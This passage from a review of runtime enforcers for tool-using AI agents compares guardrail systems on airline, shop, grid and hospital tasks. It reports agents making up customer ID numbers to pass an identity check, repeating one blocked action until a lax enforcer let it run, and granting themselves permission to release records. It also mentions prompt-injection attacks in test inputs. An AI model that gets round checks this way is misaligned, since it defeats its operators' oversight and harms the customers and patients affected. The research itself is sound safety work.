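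He and colleagues compared both kinds on the airline tasks. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model as judge.

| Agent's model | Violations without an enforcer | With NeMo Guardrails | With AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29 | 23 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25 | 25 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 23 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 11 | 7 |

AgentSpec's remaining violations show that a fixed check is limited by its rules. Checks can also be useful without a proof that they work. LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses in production, detects manipulated prompts, audits the agent's reasoning and analyses its code. According to the survey, it cut the success rate of attacks in one benchmark by 90%, to 1.75%. ProbGuard uses earlier runs to estimate how likely a violation is, and reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65% in a test with household agents.

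Many systems mix fixed rules with heuristic judgments. MENTOR's rules are fixed, but a language model first translates the user's request and some tool results into the terms that the rules use. If the model wrongly labels a request as urgent, the enforcer will apply the rule correctly but to false information. Kekatos and colleagues separate such guesses from definite results by giving their enforcer four verdicts: satisfied, violated, presumably satisfied and presumably violated. A heuristic check can produce only the "presumably" verdicts, and the operator decides in advance whether the enforcer refuses a presumed violation or asks a human. In their test, one of the nine attacks succeeded when the enforcer refused only definite violations.

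### What refusals cost

Dantas and colleagues describe a "verifier tax": an enforcer can block nearly all unsafe steps, and the agent may still fail to complete the task safely. The finding comes from a single study, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*. Their enforcer intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely in most settings. Other tests found that enforcement improved results. Three of the experiments differ in several important ways:

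| Test | What checks the calls | What follows a refusal | Agent's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | The same language model that proposes them | Up to three attempts, then the last call runs anyway | GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B |
| Reddy and colleagues | Short programs that read the database | The call does not run; the agent gets a reason | GPT-4o mini, later GPT-5.2 |
| Kekatos and colleagues | Fixed rules, applied to a copy of the simulated world | The call does not run; the agent gets a reason | Llama 3.2 3B |

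Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 episodes of airline and shop tasks. The agents often made up a customer's ID number to get past the required identity check, and they rarely recovered after a refusal. GPT-OSS-20B completed 21% of the simpler tasks in which the enforcer had intervened, and success in the complicated shop tasks was close to zero. The enforcer also multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

The survey interprets this as evidence that agents look for other unsafe routes when an enforcer blocks one. But Sah and colleagues let the third proposal through even if the checking model still rejected it, so that the episode could continue. An agent could therefore complete a task unsafely by proposing the same action three times, without finding another route. An enforcer with this exception isn't sound, and its results don't show what would happen with one that always blocks. The 94% is also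 ambiguous because the study gives it once as a share of actions and once as a share of episodes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low because nobody has replicated it.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used small programs, called gates, that compare a proposed call with the airline's database. On 50 airline tasks with five runs each, four gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini from 29.6% to 42.0%. When the researchers repeated the test with 15 new runs per task, the improvement was almost the same, from 30.8% to 43.1%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

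Blocking calls can raise success because the airline's tools carry out any well-formed command, even a forbidden one. If the agent cancels a non-refundable ticket, the task fails but the tool reports no error. In 78% of the failures without gates, the final database was wrong and no tool had reported an error. A gate blocks the forbidden call and returns a message that the agent can respond to. In one task, the user gives false information to obtain a cancellation. The agents handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs with gates, because the gate relied on the database rather than the user's claims, and in at most 1 of 16 without them.

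The benefit disappeared in the shop tasks, where the tools already rejected forbidden commands. Success was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. Even in the airline tasks, the gates sometimes left an agent stuck. In one, the agent repeatedly got the same refusal and failed all five runs.

Kekatos and colleagues measured a different drawback, the number of calls the enforcer refused. They ran 12 episodes in each condition, with and without a malicious instruction hidden in the agent's input.

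| Episodes | Prohibited outcome without the enforcer | With the enforcer | Refused calls per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an attack | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2.4 |
| Without an attack | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4.6 |

The enforcer refused almost twice as many calls in episodes without an attack as in those with one, even though 11 of the 12 unprotected runs without an attack had ended without a violation. The agent can try something else after a refusal and still complete the task, but each refusal uses time and tokens. The sample was tiny, and the model was so small that a stronger agent might trigger far fewer refusals.

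In a larger test, the researchers replaced the language model with a simple program that always tried the fastest evacuation first. Over 400 episodes, the enforcer reduced violations from 77% to 0%, but the share of patient records that reached a hospital fell from 100% to 85%. In each of the 60 failed episodes, no permitted hospital was within reach, so a correct enforcer had to let the task fail. When there was a permitted option, the program always found it, usually after two extra calls. A language model may be less persistent or may misread the reason for the refusal, as the agents in the other two studies sometimes did.

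### Why enforcers refuse calls instead of overwriting them

The shields for circuits and vehicles had to overwrite a bad output because the system could not wait. A tool-using agent normally waits for the result of each call, so the enforcer can return a refusal instead and let the agent try again. The short delay this causes is harmless for most office tasks.

To overwrite a tool call, the enforcer would also have to choose a replacement, and tool calls rarely have a nearest safe alternative that everyone would agree on. If the company forbids a business-class flight, the closest permitted action might be an economy flight on the same day, a train, or a question to the traveller. If the enforcer guesses wrong, it could buy a ticket nobody wanted. MENTOR computes a permitted call for such cases but only suggests it to the agent. The survey found one system, Agent-C, that substitutes a permitted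 call for a forbidden one. The substitution improved task performance in Agent-C's own evaluation.

There is usually also no model of the environment, which an enforcer needs to work out the safe region. Few companies can simulate how a customer will respond to an email or what a website will contain tomorrow. MENTOR's game covers only the categories of results that its rules mention, such as "under 500 kilometres".

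Power grids are an exception, because operators have accurate simulators. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that had to repair a simulated grid with overloaded lines. The enforcer first tried each proposed action on a copy of the grid. One action was not enough to repair the grid, so an enforcer that required a full repair after every action refused each first step, and the agent repaired the grid in 0 of 21 runs.

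A looser enforcer allowed an action if the total overload did not rise by more than a small margin. With the best version of this enforcer, the agent recovered in 9 of 21 runs. Adding up the overloads can hide a dangerous change. If an action changes the overloads on two lines from 10 and 10 to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1 although one line is now much worse. SiLR checks each line separately and allows an action only if no new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than about 5%. With this rule, the agent recovered in all 21 runs.

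Zhou and colleagues chose three scenarios for that comparison. Over all 24 scenarios, with five runs each, the difference was smaller. The system recovered in 96 of 120 runs under the rule based on the total and in all 120 under SiLR. The 5% allowance applies at every step, so over eight steps an overload could in theory grow by almost half. Even with a simulator, SiLR only accepts or refuses proposals, and the language model has to find the next one.

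### Rules that a model writes

Most policies exist only as text, and translating them into formal rules by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model write the rules. These translations can be unreliable. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark for translating descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, 96.1% of the translations were well-formed, but GPT-4o captured the intended meaning in only 24.8% of cases, and the best specially trained model in 34.2%. The benchmark did not test safety rules, but the danger is the same, because an enforcer with a mistranslated rule enforces the wrong thing without producing an error message.

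MENTOR uses three language-model agents to catch such errors. One translates the manual into rules. A second writes example runs from the manual and labels each as permitted or forbidden. A program compares these labels with the results of applying the rules and sends disagreements back to the translator. The third agent settles disputes by consulting the manual. The comparison misses an error if the first two agents misread a sentence in the same way. Anand and colleagues accept that a successful comparison does not prove the rules correct, and they found that results were worse when weaker models wrote the rules.

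For Soteria, people checked the generated rules against the policy clause by clause, which took a few hours for each of the three task collections. The resulting sets contained 24, 33 and 41 formulas. When the researchers examined their test results, they still had to correct wrong rules and add missing ones.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaAct*, restrict what the model can write. It fills in one of six templates, such as "A must happen once before B" or "do not repeat an action that changed nothing". A fixed program turns the template into a check and rejects combinations that make no sense. The system then replays the check on recorded runs and accepts it only under three conditions:

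- It would have blocked at least one action in 30% or more of the failed runs.
- It would have blocked no more than 15% of the useful actions in the successful and partly successful runs.
- It would have blocked no more than 10% of the actions in the successful runs.

The replay needs no further calls to a model and can expose serious mistakes. When the model saw only failed runs of a shopping task, its first rules would have wrongly interfered with 61.4% of the successful runs. The researchers then gave it examples of success too. But a replay can test only situations in the records, and a rule that sometimes blocks a useful action may still pass.

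Zhao and colleagues compared these checks with the same rules written as advice in the agent's instructions. In a simulated science laboratory, the agent had to select the thermometer before the object it wanted to measure, because the wrong order could end the task immediately. Agents with written advice broke the rules in 70% of episodes, as often as agents without it. With the checks, violations fell to zero and the average score rose by 10.1 points. In the shopping task, violations fell from 40% to 1% and the score rose by 8.0 points. The higher scores are better evidence that the rules were useful than the low violation rates, which are unsurprising because the researchers used the same checks to count violations.

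Bad rules can be worse than no rules. In the same shopping task, AgentSpec with rules written by a language model scored 0, while a simple agent without an enforcer scored 57.6. Reddy and colleagues compared every call blocked by the hand-written airline gates with the correct solution. The cancellation gate was right in all 161 cases, but the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42. Removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate, while removing any of the other four gates they examined raised it.

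Randomly generated test cases can reveal errors that hand-written ones miss. Kekatos and colleagues used them to discover that their enforcer refused a legitimate data connection in all 33 cases, because two parts of the program looked up the same permission under different names.

They also found that three tools could place a patient's record in a forbidden location without passing the relevant check, and that the agent could grant itself permission to release records. Neither problem was an error in the rules. The researchers fixed the first with a test that tries every record-placing tool on a forbidden location and requires a refusal each time. To fix the second, they made the enforcer record who issued each permission and ignore any that came from the agent.
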